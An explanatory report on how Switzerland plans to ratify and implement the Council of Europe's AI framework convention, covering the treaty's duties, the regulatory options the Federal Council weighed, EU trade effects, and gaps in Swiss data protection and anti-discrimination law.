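# Switzerland's approach to AI regulation and the Council of Europe convention

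## What the convention requires and how Switzerland can join it

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence, which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To meet the convention's terms, the government will amend existing laws instead of proposing a general AI act. It will do this sector by sector as far as possible, and the Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) gives healthcare and transport as examples of such sectors.

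Switzerland has since signed the convention but has not ratified it, and as of early December 2026 the government has published no bill. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) is writing one with the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the foreign ministry. According to OFCOM's page *Artificial Intelligence* (28 October 2026), the public consultation on the draft should start in spring 2027.

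### How the treaty came about

The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Switzerland joined in 1963. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. Work on an AI treaty began in 2019, when an ad hoc committee studied whether one was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by OFCOM official Thomas Schneider, took over in 2022 and wrote the text. Switzerland also had a delegation in the negotiations, with members from OFCOM, the FOJ and the foreign ministry, according to the FOJ's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a legal analysis that compares the convention with Swiss federal law.

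Fifty-seven states negotiated the convention, including all 46 members of the Council of Europe. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), seven of the other eleven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the rest were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The EU also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The talks ended in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments meet, adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed it for Switzerland in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance.

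### What a state takes on

The convention obliges states to make sure that existing human rights protections, such as those for privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing, still work when AI systems are used. It creates no new human rights. Its duties apply throughout the life of a system, from planning and data collection to retirement, so a skewed training set can be as much of a problem as a discriminatory decision.

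Article 2 of the convention, reprinted in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), broadly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The drafters took the wording from the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023. The convention's definition is meant to exclude simpler software that only carries out rules written by people. The FOJ gives the example of a car system that recognises a pedestrian in the camera's pixels. The system may recommend braking or decide to brake, and either output counts.

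The convention's general duties require a state to keep the use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations (Article 4) and to try to protect democratic institutions and processes, including judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely (Article 5).

Articles 7 to 13 then set out seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. Most are only a sentence or two long, and how much they require of a state depends largely on their verbs. A state must have measures "to ensure" accountability, while it must take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability. The article on safe innovation only calls on states to make supervised environments for testing AI systems possible.

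The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the example of human review before or after the decision. States must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty would probably apply to a chatbot on a government website, but not to a police operation that depends on concealment.

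These duties have thresholds, and each state decides for itself what counts as a "significant" effect or a "substantially informed" decision, so two countries could ratify the same text and apply it quite differently.

Article 16, on risk and impact management, requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and how likely the harm is, and they must apply repeatedly over a system's life, because some risks only show up after wide deployment. They must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and considering the views of the people whose rights are at stake. The FOJ's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), prepared for a workshop with outside participants,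 treats an impact assessment before deployment as the core of these measures. The committee that drafted the convention has produced a method for such assessments, HUDERIA, which states may adapt or ignore.

Finally, each state must set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and money to do so. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, the state reports to the Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of the member states' representatives. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone, and the convention has no court of its own.

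### How much it leaves to each state

Article 16(4) of the convention obliges a state to assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium or some other measure for AI uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not ban any practices itself, unlike the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which prohibits a list of them. Switzerland therefore has to assess whether to outlaw, say, emotion recognition or social scoring (both examples from the FOJ's workshop papers), but it would comply if it took the question seriously and chose a milder measure. So far the Federal Council regards concrete bans as premature, according to *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, datenrecht.ch's summary of the Council's answer to a question in Parliament.

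The same latitude runs through the rest of the text. Nearly every duty is a duty to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a law already on the books will do if it achieves the result. The Council of Europe's explanatory report counts administrative guidance, court rulings and even non-binding measures as possible means. (The report is an aid to understanding the convention, not an authoritative interpretation of it.)

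Swiss constitutional law limits this freedom. The Federal Constitution requires Parliament to put all important legal rules in a federal act, and the FOJ concludes that this includes the main principles and rules for carrying out the convention. An ordinance or a circular would not be enough for these.

People in Switzerland also cannot simply sue on the basis of the convention. The FOJ reads it as an instruction to states that is too general for courts to apply directly to individual cases, though it does not rule out that a court might decide otherwise about a particular provision. If someone complained that Switzerland had failed to act, a Swiss court would most likely do no more than urge the legislature to act. An indirect route is the European Court of Human Rights, which might treat a failure to carry out the convention as a breach of a right that the older human rights convention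 protects, such as respect for private life.

### Public bodies and private actors

Article 3 treats the public and private sectors differently. This was the hard part of the negotiations, because some states wanted the convention to cover the private sector and others did not.

The state must apply the convention to what public authorities do with AI. "Public authority" covers every level of government, down to the municipality, as well as private actors working on an authority's behalf, such as a company that runs a benefits system under contract with a town.

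For all other private actors, the state must "address" the risks and impacts in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to these actors as well or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and it may change the declaration at any time.

Parties' declarations differ on how they will cover private actors, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Norway undertakes to apply the convention's chapters to private actors, and the EU does the same through its AI Act. Ukraine opts for other appropriate measures but does not specify them.

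Critics disliked the compromise from the start. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from the national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. It welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it. The complaint seems partly fair, because a state that picks the second option still has a binding duty, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell when the state has failed to meet it.

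How much this matters in Switzerland depends on a declaration it has not yet made. The FOJ doubts that circulars and voluntary codes alone would satisfy the convention in the private sector. New duties for companies generally need an act of Parliament because they affect economic freedom, a fundamental right in Switzerland. The FOJ also doubts that self-regulation would achieve the convention's goals without some pressure from the state. Its analysis therefore assumes that Switzerland will apply the convention's provisions to the private sector.

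That assumption comes with a large qualification, because the FOJ would apply the convention to private dealings only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties. In Swiss law they only sometimes do, since they mainly protect people against the state. As an example of a case the convention would not cover, the FOJ gives a robot mower that cuts only half the lawn. The owner may have a warranty claim, but nobody's fundamental rights are at stake.

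### What falls outside

National defence is out of scope entirely.

The exemption for national security is more limited. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary police work, at least where national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security.

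The convention exempts research and development as long as the system is not yet available for use and the testing cannot interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases the system, the system should in principle comply with the convention. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this also applies to how the developer designed and built it.

### Who has joined

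The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the last required ratification arrived on 10 March, the convention would enter into force on 1 July.

On 23 October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, among them Norway, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău described in CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more are needed, at least three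 of them from member states. No EU country appears on the list in its own name, so as the list stands, the treaty's entry into force depends on Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Switzerland.

### The Swiss path to ratification

Signing the convention commits Switzerland to little, but becoming a party to it requires roughly the same procedure as passing a major federal law.

Once the FOJ and its partners finish a draft, the Federal Council opens a consultation (Vernehmlassung), which normally lasts at least three months. Anyone may comment, but the government writes to certain groups directly. In February 2025, it opened a single consultation on both approving and implementing a treaty about international crimes. The justice ministry (EJPD)'s letter, *Genehmigung und Umsetzung des Übereinkommens von Ljubljana und Den Haag* (2025), listed the cantons, the political parties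 and the national associations of communes, cities, mountain regions and business.

The Federal Council then revises the draft in light of the comments and sends it to Parliament with an explanatory message called a dispatch (Botschaft). Both chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, must approve the treaty and pass the changes to Swiss law.

The convention may then go to a popular vote. Under Article 141 of the Federal Constitution, a treaty is open to an optional referendum if it contains important legislative provisions or if implementing it requires federal legislation. The convention almost certainly qualifies, because the FOJ considers that the main rules need a federal act. Opponents would have 100 days from official publication to collect 50,000 signatures; eight cantons can also demand a vote. A simple majority of those voting would decide. Parliament may put the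 treaty and the legal changes into a single decree, so that one vote decides both.

If nobody calls a referendum, or if the voters approve, the Federal Council can ratify the convention by depositing an instrument of ratification with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Switzerland must submit its declaration on private actors by the time it does so. The same waiting period of just over three months applies to a country that joins after the treaty is in force.

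### What the cantons must do

Switzerland's 26 cantons legislate on many everyday matters and are largely responsible for schools. The Federal Constitution requires them, like the federal government, to respect international law, so they must carry out the convention in the areas they govern. Federal data protection law covers companies and federal bodies, while cantonal law mostly governs how cantonal and communal offices handle personal data. A federal amendment may therefore not apply to a canton's use of AI in its tax office.

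The FOJ left cantonal and communal law out of its analysis, so each canton will have to check its own rules. Some of this work has begun. A report from the canton of Zug has chapters on how its administration and courts could use AI and on the rules the canton needs.

Federal states can reduce this problem by making a reservation under Article 33, the only one the convention allows. It lets them take on obligations only in line with their internal division of powers, provided that the convention applies fully to the central government. For matters that belong to the constituent states, the central government must then inform those states of the relevant provisions, recommend the provisions and encourage the states to act on them. Switzerland made no such reservation when it signed but could still make one at ratification. It may not need to, since the cantons' duty to respect international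 law already goes further than encouragement.

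## Choosing between three ways to regulate AI

Until recently the Swiss government saw no need for common rules on AI. A federal working group concluded in 2019 that existing law was broadly sufficient, and each federal office then dealt with AI in its own field. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council reopened the question by asking OFCOM's parent ministry and the foreign ministry to set out, by the end of 2024, ways of regulating AI that would be compatible with both the convention and the EU AI Act. The resulting overview of options, OFCOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), was the basis for the Federal Council's decision of 12 February 2025.

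### The studies behind the overview

About 25 federal bodies took part in the work, with OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe division in charge. The Federal Council had told them to start from existing Swiss law, pay particular attention to fundamental rights and not assume an answer. Companies, academics and civil society groups could present their positions at open meetings during 2024, and officials met representatives of the cantonal governments. The overview covers only legal and regulatory questions, so it leaves out education, infrastructure, security and sustainability.

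It draws on three studies. One of them, the FOJ's legal analysis, found that ratifying the convention would require new rules in certain areas, while moving towards the EU AI Act would require extensive legislation.

OFCOM compared 20 countries between spring and autumn 2024 and found no dominant model. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred to regulate sector by sector. Canada, Brazil and South Korea were working on horizontal laws, whose rules apply to AI in every sector. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for private companies. Six of the 20 countries were EU members with the same AI Act, so the comparison covers fewer than 20 independent choices. All 20 governments saw a need to act, but the comparison gave the Federal Council little reason to prefer one method over another.

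The third study, OFCOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), centres on a survey of the federal administration. From 11 to 28 March 2024, OFCOM asked 66 bodies what they were doing about AI in their fields, and whether they saw a need for horizontal regulation or thought the sectoral approach was enough on its own. Forty-one replied.

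According to the survey report, 80% of respondents found a purely sectoral approach insufficient and a cross-sector one sensible. The overview reports more cautiously that a majority found the sectoral approach insufficient and that 80% considered a cross-sector approach "nicht abwegig" (roughly "not unreasonable"). The questionnaire offered only a yes or a no on this point, so the survey report's stronger wording seems closer to what people answered.

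Even so, the 80% result is weaker evidence than it appears. If all 41 bodies answered the question, 80% is about 33 bodies, or half of those OFCOM approached. The Federal Chancellery, the Federal Office of Transport, the cybersecurity office and the federal anti-racism unit did not reply. Respondents could define AI as they liked, and the questionnaire did not distinguish between a few common rules and a full EU-style law.

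In the survey, many of the officials who would have to carry out a sectoral approach doubted that it could work alone. They feared that some sectors would get rules much later than others and that the rules would diverge. They also thought it inefficient for every office to build its own expertise.

### What each approach would involve

The overview describes three approaches, each building on the one before. The least ambitious was to carry on as before and leave the convention unratified. Federal offices would change the laws in their own fields when they saw a need, and could place duties on public bodies, companies or both. Existing regulators, such as the financial market supervisor FINMA, might take on extra tasks. There would be no new institutions and no overall coordination.

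Ratifying the convention would add common rules to this sectoral work, particularly on transparency, risk assessment and supervision. OFCOM thought some cross-sector measures would be necessary even if Switzerland implemented the treaty modestly. It did not decide whether the measures should go into existing laws or a new one, and outlined two versions.

| | Minimal implementation | Fuller implementation |
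|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Could cover systems the state uses | Could also cover private systems |
| Risk and impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited group of private actors, in less detail | More private actors, in more detail, possibly with an authority's approval |
| Discrimination | Possible further measures, but no extension of constitutional guarantees | Possibly stronger protection against discrimination by private actors |
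| Supervision | Mostly existing authorities, which could investigate but not issue rulings or penalties | Authorities that could also issue rulings or penalties |
| Federal coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

These are examples of what Switzerland could do, and OFCOM did not work them out in detail.

The most ambitious approach was to ratify the convention and also regulate AI systems as products, along the lines of the EU AI Act. Swiss law would sort systems into risk classes that mirror the EU's. Public and private providers and users of AI systems would have to, for example, assess risks, meet data quality standards and keep detailed documentation. OFCOM thought this would probably require a separate law. Switzerland would also have to decide whether the bodies supervising the convention should check products too.

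OFCOM did not estimate costs for Switzerland because it considered the options too general. It expected continuing the sector-by-sector approach to cost the least. For an EU-style law, it cited the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated compliance costs at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk systems, plus another 2–5% for conformity assessments. Systems outside the high-risk class would not incur these costs. Swiss companies already subject to the EU AI Act would probably pay nothing extra.

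### Innovation, rights and trust

The overview assesses the approaches against three aims, which the Federal Council later adopted: strengthening Switzerland as a place for innovation, protecting fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and increasing public trust in AI.

Continuing to regulate AI sector by sector would leave companies the most freedom. But OFCOM expected this approach to do badly on rights and trust, because problems such as opaque decisions occur in every sector and separate solutions would leave gaps and contradictions. The advantage for business is also uncertain, since a company active in several sectors might have to follow several sets of rules.

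Ratifying the convention would address fundamental rights more directly. A minimal implementation would mainly bind the state, while a fuller one would protect people more widely but also burden companies more. OFCOM thought effective coordination and supervision could strengthen public trust, which is an argument for giving the supervisors real powers.

An EU-style law would restrict companies most. It would probably also create new barriers to imports from countries outside the EU that do not follow the AI Act, but it could make exports to the EU easier. OFCOM thought such a law could increase trust only if it stayed clear and transparent.

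These are officials' judgements, and they had little data to test them. OFCOM had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few businesses replied to its questionnaire about the EU AI Act. On trust, the overview cites the 2024 Mobiliar DigitalBarometer, a survey in which people had rather little confidence that the state would regulate AI appropriately. This finding may be a reason to regulate better, but it does not show that more regulation would make people trust AI.

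Some ways of promoting innovation do not depend on which approach Switzerland chooses. One is the regulatory sandbox, in which the authorities exempt approved projects from certain rules so that companies can try out new technology. OFCOM suggested examining this option, but warned that a sandbox can give participating companies an unfair advantage over competitors.

### The trade argument

The main argument for following the EU AI Act concerned exports. Under the mutual recognition agreement, Switzerland and the EU accept each other's product conformity assessments. The agreement covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial goods by value. If a Swiss body assesses a lift under Swiss rules, for example, the manufacturer can sell it in the EU without a second assessment.

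The AI Act affects 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices and vehicles. If a product in one of these sectors contains AI and already needs an assessment by an outside body, the act can class it as high-risk and add requirements that the agreement does not cover.

A Swiss manufacturer of a high-risk machine would therefore need an additional assessment by a body in the EU. It would also have to appoint a representative there for the AI aspects and put the importer's address on the packaging. Neither ratifying the convention nor continuing to regulate sector by sector would remove these requirements unless Switzerland also aligned its machinery rules with the AI Act and the EU agreed to recognise them.

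An EU-style Swiss law would provide the necessary alignment, but the EU would still have to agree to extend the mutual recognition agreement. OFCOM thought this could happen in 2028 at the earliest, because a wider package of Swiss-EU agreements had to enter into force first. Until then the manufacturer would need two assessments. Its machines would also have to meet EU-style standards even if it sold them only in Switzerland.

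Medical devices show that matching the EU's rules may not be enough. New EU rules for these products took effect in May 2021, and Switzerland passed equivalent legislation, but the EU refused to update the agreement because negotiations on institutional questions had made too little progress. Swiss manufacturers of medical devices therefore already need an assessment body and a representative in the EU. An EU-style AI law would give them new duties at home without restoring their old access, unless the EU changed its position. OFCOM warned that the same could happen to machinery, toys and construction products.

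Many Swiss companies have to comply with the AI Act whatever Switzerland decides. It applies to them when they put an AI system on the EU market or into service there. It can also apply when a system is in Switzerland but someone in the EU uses its output. A Zurich company that ranks job applicants for an employer in Munich could fall under the act even if its software runs only in Zurich. A Swiss contractor could also fall under it if an EU client hires the contractor for work connected with a high-risk system.

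The act bases its duties on risk class. It prohibits some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for limited-risk ones and leaves the rest largely unregulated. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules.

The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the act's general starting date and August 2027 as the starting date for high-risk AI in the 12 product sectors. Those dates come from the original act, which the EU amended in 2026, so they are no longer reliable.

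Trade is a weaker reason to copy the AI Act than it first appears, because companies that export AI products to the EU have to comply with the Act anyway. A matching Swiss law would help them only if the EU agreed to recognise it.

### What the Federal Council decided

The Federal Council chose to ratify the convention without following the EU AI Act. According to OFCOM's English text of the decision, legislative changes should be "sector-specific as far as possible", with general rules only in "central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection". The government will also develop non-binding measures, such as self-declaration agreements or industry solutions.

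The Federal Council put the justice ministry in charge of the bill, which was to deal particularly with transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. OFCOM's ministry was to plan the non-binding measures and to consider how well Switzerland's approach fits with those of its main trading partners.

The decision did not specify whether the implementation would be minimal or fuller, which companies must assess risks, or whether supervisors may impose penalties. The law firm Homburger noted in *Swiss AI Regulation* that the Federal Council had not yet decided which specific changes to propose. In October 2025 the FOJ was still asking outside participants for their views on implementation.

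The government seems to lean towards the minimal version. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, the Federal Council has said that the rules will mainly affect the state, and will bind private actors where necessary if fundamental rights may be at stake. This is not conclusive, because the fuller version would also allow different duties for the state and companies.

The convention may not require Switzerland to regulate much more. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, the legal scholar Florent Thouvenin (2026) argues that it requires rules for private actors in only two situations. One is where a fundamental right binds them directly, which he thinks is probably true only of the right to equal pay for women and men. The other is where their activities affect how democracy works, as those of the media and large online platforms can.

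The overview also counts cases where fundamental rights affect private dealings indirectly, through ordinary private law. That reading covers more companies, which matters most to those who want a strict minimum. Thouvenin himself would go beyond the convention in some areas, such as automated decisions.

The decision partly meets the surveyed officials' wishes. OFCOM's questionnaire listed eight problems that a horizontal law might address. The Federal Council's instructions for the bill clearly cover three of them: transparency, discrimination and privacy. They do not mention cybersecurity, liability, product approval, manipulation or intellectual property. If the bill leaves these to individual offices, the respondents' worries about delays and conflicting rules will remain.

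General rules could still help indirectly. In its legal analysis, the FOJ expects that such rules, on transparency for example, would often also improve protection under civil liability and criminal law. Every subject the Federal Council named for the bill also applies across sectors, so the law may be less sector-specific than the decision suggests.

### Business and its critics

Switzerland's main business federation, economiesuisse, welcomed the decision in a statement the same day, *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*. It argued that existing law already covers many questions about AI, and it wanted lawmakers to respond to specific gaps and problems in individual sectors instead of restricting the technology in advance. It said strict or detailed rules could slow innovation and put Swiss companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries with lighter regulation.

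To support this, economiesuisse quoted the overview's remark that Switzerland's technology-neutral laws provide a stable foundation. It left out the next sentence, in which OFCOM wrote that some changes were already necessary and that the current framework would probably not achieve the three aims satisfactorily.

The federation also rejected the AI Act as a model but wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with the EU's, to avoid new trade barriers. Both aims can be met only in part. Switzerland can avoid rules that conflict with the AI Act, but OFCOM thought that extending the mutual recognition agreement to AI would require Switzerland to impose equivalent duties on the central points.

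OFCOM found no common position among businesses, although most of those it heard from were wary of adopting the whole AI Act. Many wanted to see how EU countries applied it first. Some also asked the government to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go beyond them.

In 2024 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms, published an appeal in which a broad coalition warned that AI can discriminate and called on the Federal Council to act. After the decision, the left-wing party AL Zürich also called for tougher rules. Its *Mehr Mut bei der Regulation von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) welcomed the plan to ratify the convention but called the decision too hesitant and short-sighted. The party wanted comprehensive protection for fundamental rights and democracy, and pointed to the growing power of technology companies.

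The critics have a good point about discrimination. The constitution forbids the state to discriminate, but according to the overview, Swiss law covers discrimination by private actors only piecemeal. economiesuisse would presumably want lawmakers to address this with narrow amendments. That could work for known problems, but new ones may harm people before anyone identifies them.

Thouvenin also offers businesses a legal argument. He agrees with the Federal Council's refusal to regulate AI as a technology. He thinks a general duty on private actors to make their AI systems transparent would be hard to justify, because it would interfere with economic freedom and the protection of property, including trade secrets. He finds transparency duties easier to defend where they serve a specific public interest, such as health with medical devices. This is a serious objection to a sweeping transparency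 law, but it does not count against giving supervisors the power to impose penalties or improving protection from discrimination.

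## Finding the gaps in Swiss law and drafting binding rules

Swiss law already applies to AI. For example, the Criminal Code's offence of identity misuse applies regardless of the tool used, so it covers using a deepfake to impersonate another person for gain. In its legal analysis of August 2024, the FOJ concluded that existing rules would implement part of the convention. Parliament would have to add rules, mainly to make AI systems more transparent, assess their effects on fundamental rights and supervise their use.

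Much of the existing law is in the federal Data Protection Act, whose revised version has applied since September 2023. The table compares the main articles of the convention with federal law and draws largely on the FOJ's workshop papers of October 2025.

| Article | What the convention asks for | What Swiss law has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: democratic processes | Protection of democratic institutions, the courts and free opinion | Guarantee of free voting, votes that courts can annul, criminal and data protection law | Nothing urgent |
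| 19: public consultation | Public discussion of important questions about AI | Consultation procedure for draft laws | Nothing |
| 8: transparency and oversight | Identifiable AI content, systems that people can understand and oversee | Publication of federal source code, data protection duties | General duty to disclose AI, labelling, compulsory register |
| 13: safe innovation | Supervised test environments, where appropriate | Pilot projects in several fields | Clear definitions and conditions |
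| 14: remedies | Enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain | Rights against fully automated decisions, reasons from public authorities | Rights where AI only contributes to the decision |
| 15: procedural safeguards | Effective safeguards, notice of contact with AI | Right to a hearing before public authorities | Safeguards for partly automated decisions, general notice of AI |
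| 16: risk and impact assessment | Repeated assessment of risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Data protection impact assessment | Assessment of other rights and of systems without personal data |
| 26: supervision | Independent oversight with enough powers, expertise and money | Separate authorities for separate fields | Oversight of the whole convention |

### Where existing law is enough, or nearly

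The FOJ sees no need for immediate changes to protect democratic processes. The Federal Constitution guarantees that voters can form their opinions freely, and a court can annul a vote if that guarantee was violated. The authorities may also have to publish a correction when plainly false information could seriously affect the result. These remedies should work against a deepfake of a candidate much as they would against a false leaflet.

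Online campaigning is the weak point, because Switzerland bans political advertising on radio and television but the Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) found no rules for it on the internet. The Federal Council has asked the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) for a bill on large online platforms, separate from the FOJ's work on AI. It would give platforms duties such as being more transparent and providing a procedure for reporting hate speech.

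Article 19 of the convention requires Switzerland to involve the public, which it does through its ordinary lawmaking. The consultation on the AI bill will itself satisfy this requirement, according to the FOJ's *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025), a report on its workshop with outside participants.

Several Swiss laws allow pilot projects, in which a technology can be tested for a limited time without following specific rules. For example, the Federal Roads Office can grant exemptions for trials of automated vehicles. Under the Data Protection Act, the Federal Council can sometimes let a federal body process sensitive data automatically before the law normally needed to authorise it is in force.

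Sandboxes in the narrow sense, where the regulator corrects companies' breaches without punishing them, are rarer. The FOJ finds both the terms and the legal conditions unclear. That gives companies some room to experiment but leaves them unsure what they may do. Article 13 is so loosely worded that Switzerland could probably ratify the convention without clarifying the rules.

### Transparency and decisions

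The federal administration must publish the source code of software it develops or commissions, with some exceptions. This helps less with machine learning, because neither the code nor the model's parameters readily explain a particular output. CNAI, the federal network for AI expertise, keeps a list of the administration's AI projects, but offices report theirs voluntarily.

Swiss law has no general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and no general requirement to label AI-generated content. The Data Protection Act requires organisations to tell people when they collect personal data, but they need not say in that notice that they use AI.

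Under Article 21 of the Data Protection Act, a company or federal body must inform people when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal consequences for them or affects them in a comparable way. They can state their view and ask for a person to review the decision. Article 25 also entitles them to information about the logic behind the decision.

These rights do not apply if the system only produces a score and a person then decides. The convention also covers decisions that AI "substantially informed", such as when an official relies heavily on a risk rating. The FOJ thinks Parliament needs to act on such partly automated decisions.

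Administrative law also requires public authorities to establish the facts themselves, let the people concerned take part and inspect the file, and give reasons for the decision. These duties have exceptions, for instance when the authority grants a request in full. The reasons must cover the facts and the legal argument, so an authority that cannot explain a model's output may struggle to comply even under present law.

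### Impact assessments and supervision

Article 22 of the Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment when data processing poses a high risk to people's personality rights or fundamental rights. The organisation itself judges whether the risk is high. If so, it describes the processing, evaluates the risks and sets out protective measures.

If the risk stays high despite those measures, the organisation must normally consult the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC). A private company can consult its own data protection adviser instead. The FOJ reports that companies very rarely consult the commissioner.

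This assessment does not satisfy the convention, for two reasons. It does not cover systems trained and used without personal data. It also focuses on privacy and closely related rights, so a company can complete one without properly examining discrimination.

Enforcement is weak as well. An organisation that skips a required assessment faces no immediate penalty. The commissioner can order the assessment under threat of a fine of up to 250,000 francs, and can suspend or stop the processing, but only after learning of the case.

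The FOJ is looking for a method precise enough to prevent harm and light enough that people will use it. It also doesn't want organisations to do the same work twice. Expanding the existing assessment would be the obvious solution, although the new part would have to cover more than personal data.

Supervision has similar gaps. The FDPIC deals with personal data, FINMA with risk management at banks and insurers, and OFCOM with parts of telecommunications and the media. No authority covers the whole convention, and the FOJ notes that some lack the independence the convention requires. Naming all the current regulators as supervisors would therefore not be enough.

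### Private companies and discrimination

The FOJ would apply the convention to private companies only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties, but that effect can be indirect. The Constitution requires the state to ensure that fundamental rights also apply between private parties where they are suited to it. Parliament does this by passing protective laws, and courts do it by interpreting ordinary law in line with those rights. The convention might therefore cover an AI system that screens tenants.

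In its report on the workshop, the FOJ expects the requirements for private actors to be more flexible than those for the state. Some binding duties for companies still seem likely, since the FOJ concluded in its legal analysis that self-regulation alone is not enough.

Discrimination is the hardest case. Apart from the right to equal pay, the constitution's equality rules directly bind only the state, and Switzerland has no general ban on discrimination between private parties. The Gender Equality Act protects employees in the private sector. The Disability Discrimination Act covers federal employment, training and certain services open to the public. At the end of 2024, the Federal Council proposed extending it to all employment.

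Someone who suffers discrimination because of age or ethnic origin may have to rely on the general protection of personality in the Civil Code and the Code of Obligations. Depending on the case, they can use these provisions to demand that the discrimination stop or to claim compensation.

The convention does not oblige Switzerland to close all these gaps, because it creates no new right to equal treatment. The FOJ reads it as requiring protection against discrimination by AI to be as effective as protection against discrimination elsewhere. Even this is hard to achieve, because someone rejected by an opaque system may be unable to find out which criteria counted, let alone prove discrimination.

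The FOJ therefore suggests stronger transparency duties and a compulsory analysis of discrimination risks. Both would make existing rights easier to enforce, but they would do less for people whom the law hardly protects. Learning that a company's software gave you a lower score because of your age is of limited use if you have no good legal claim. Some people want a general equal treatment act for this reason. The FOJ agrees that stronger discrimination law would help with AI too, but leaves the decision to politicians.

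### One hiring system, two employers

Suppose an AI system ranks 300 applicants for a job. It learned from past hiring decisions and tends to place women with career breaks near the bottom.

In the first case, a federal office uses the system to rank job applicants. If the system rejects the 250 lowest-ranked applicants without any human involvement, those rejections are very probably automated decisions under Article 21. The office must then tell the applicants that the decision was automated, and they can state their views, ask for a human review and request information about the logic behind the decision. If a recruiter uses the ranking to choose whom to interview, Article 21 probably does not apply, however much the ranking influenced her choice.

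The office would probably also need an impact assessment under Article 22, because a biased ranking can seriously harm people's careers. If a high risk remained, it would have to consult the FDPIC. It would need a basis in a federal act to process sensitive data, such as data on applicants' health. The constitutional ban on discrimination binds the office directly. The rules on hearings and reasons may not help applicants, because they concern formal administrative decisions and a rejection letter may not be one.

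If a private company buys the same system, Articles 21 and 22 still apply, but the company can consult its own data protection adviser instead of the FDPIC. A woman whom the system disadvantages because of her sex can rely on the Gender Equality Act. An applicant with a disability has weaker protection than at the federal office, unless the proposed extension of the disability law takes effect. An applicant whom the system marks down for a foreign-sounding name can rely mainly on the general protection of personality.

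The convention would matter most where the recruiter makes the final choice, because a ranking could well have "substantially informed" that choice. If the system can significantly affect applicants' rights, the convention requires Switzerland to ensure that the federal office documents the system and that rejected applicants can get enough information to contest the result. Switzerland must also provide for an assessment of the discrimination risk. The unpublished bill will determine how detailed these duties are and who enforces them.

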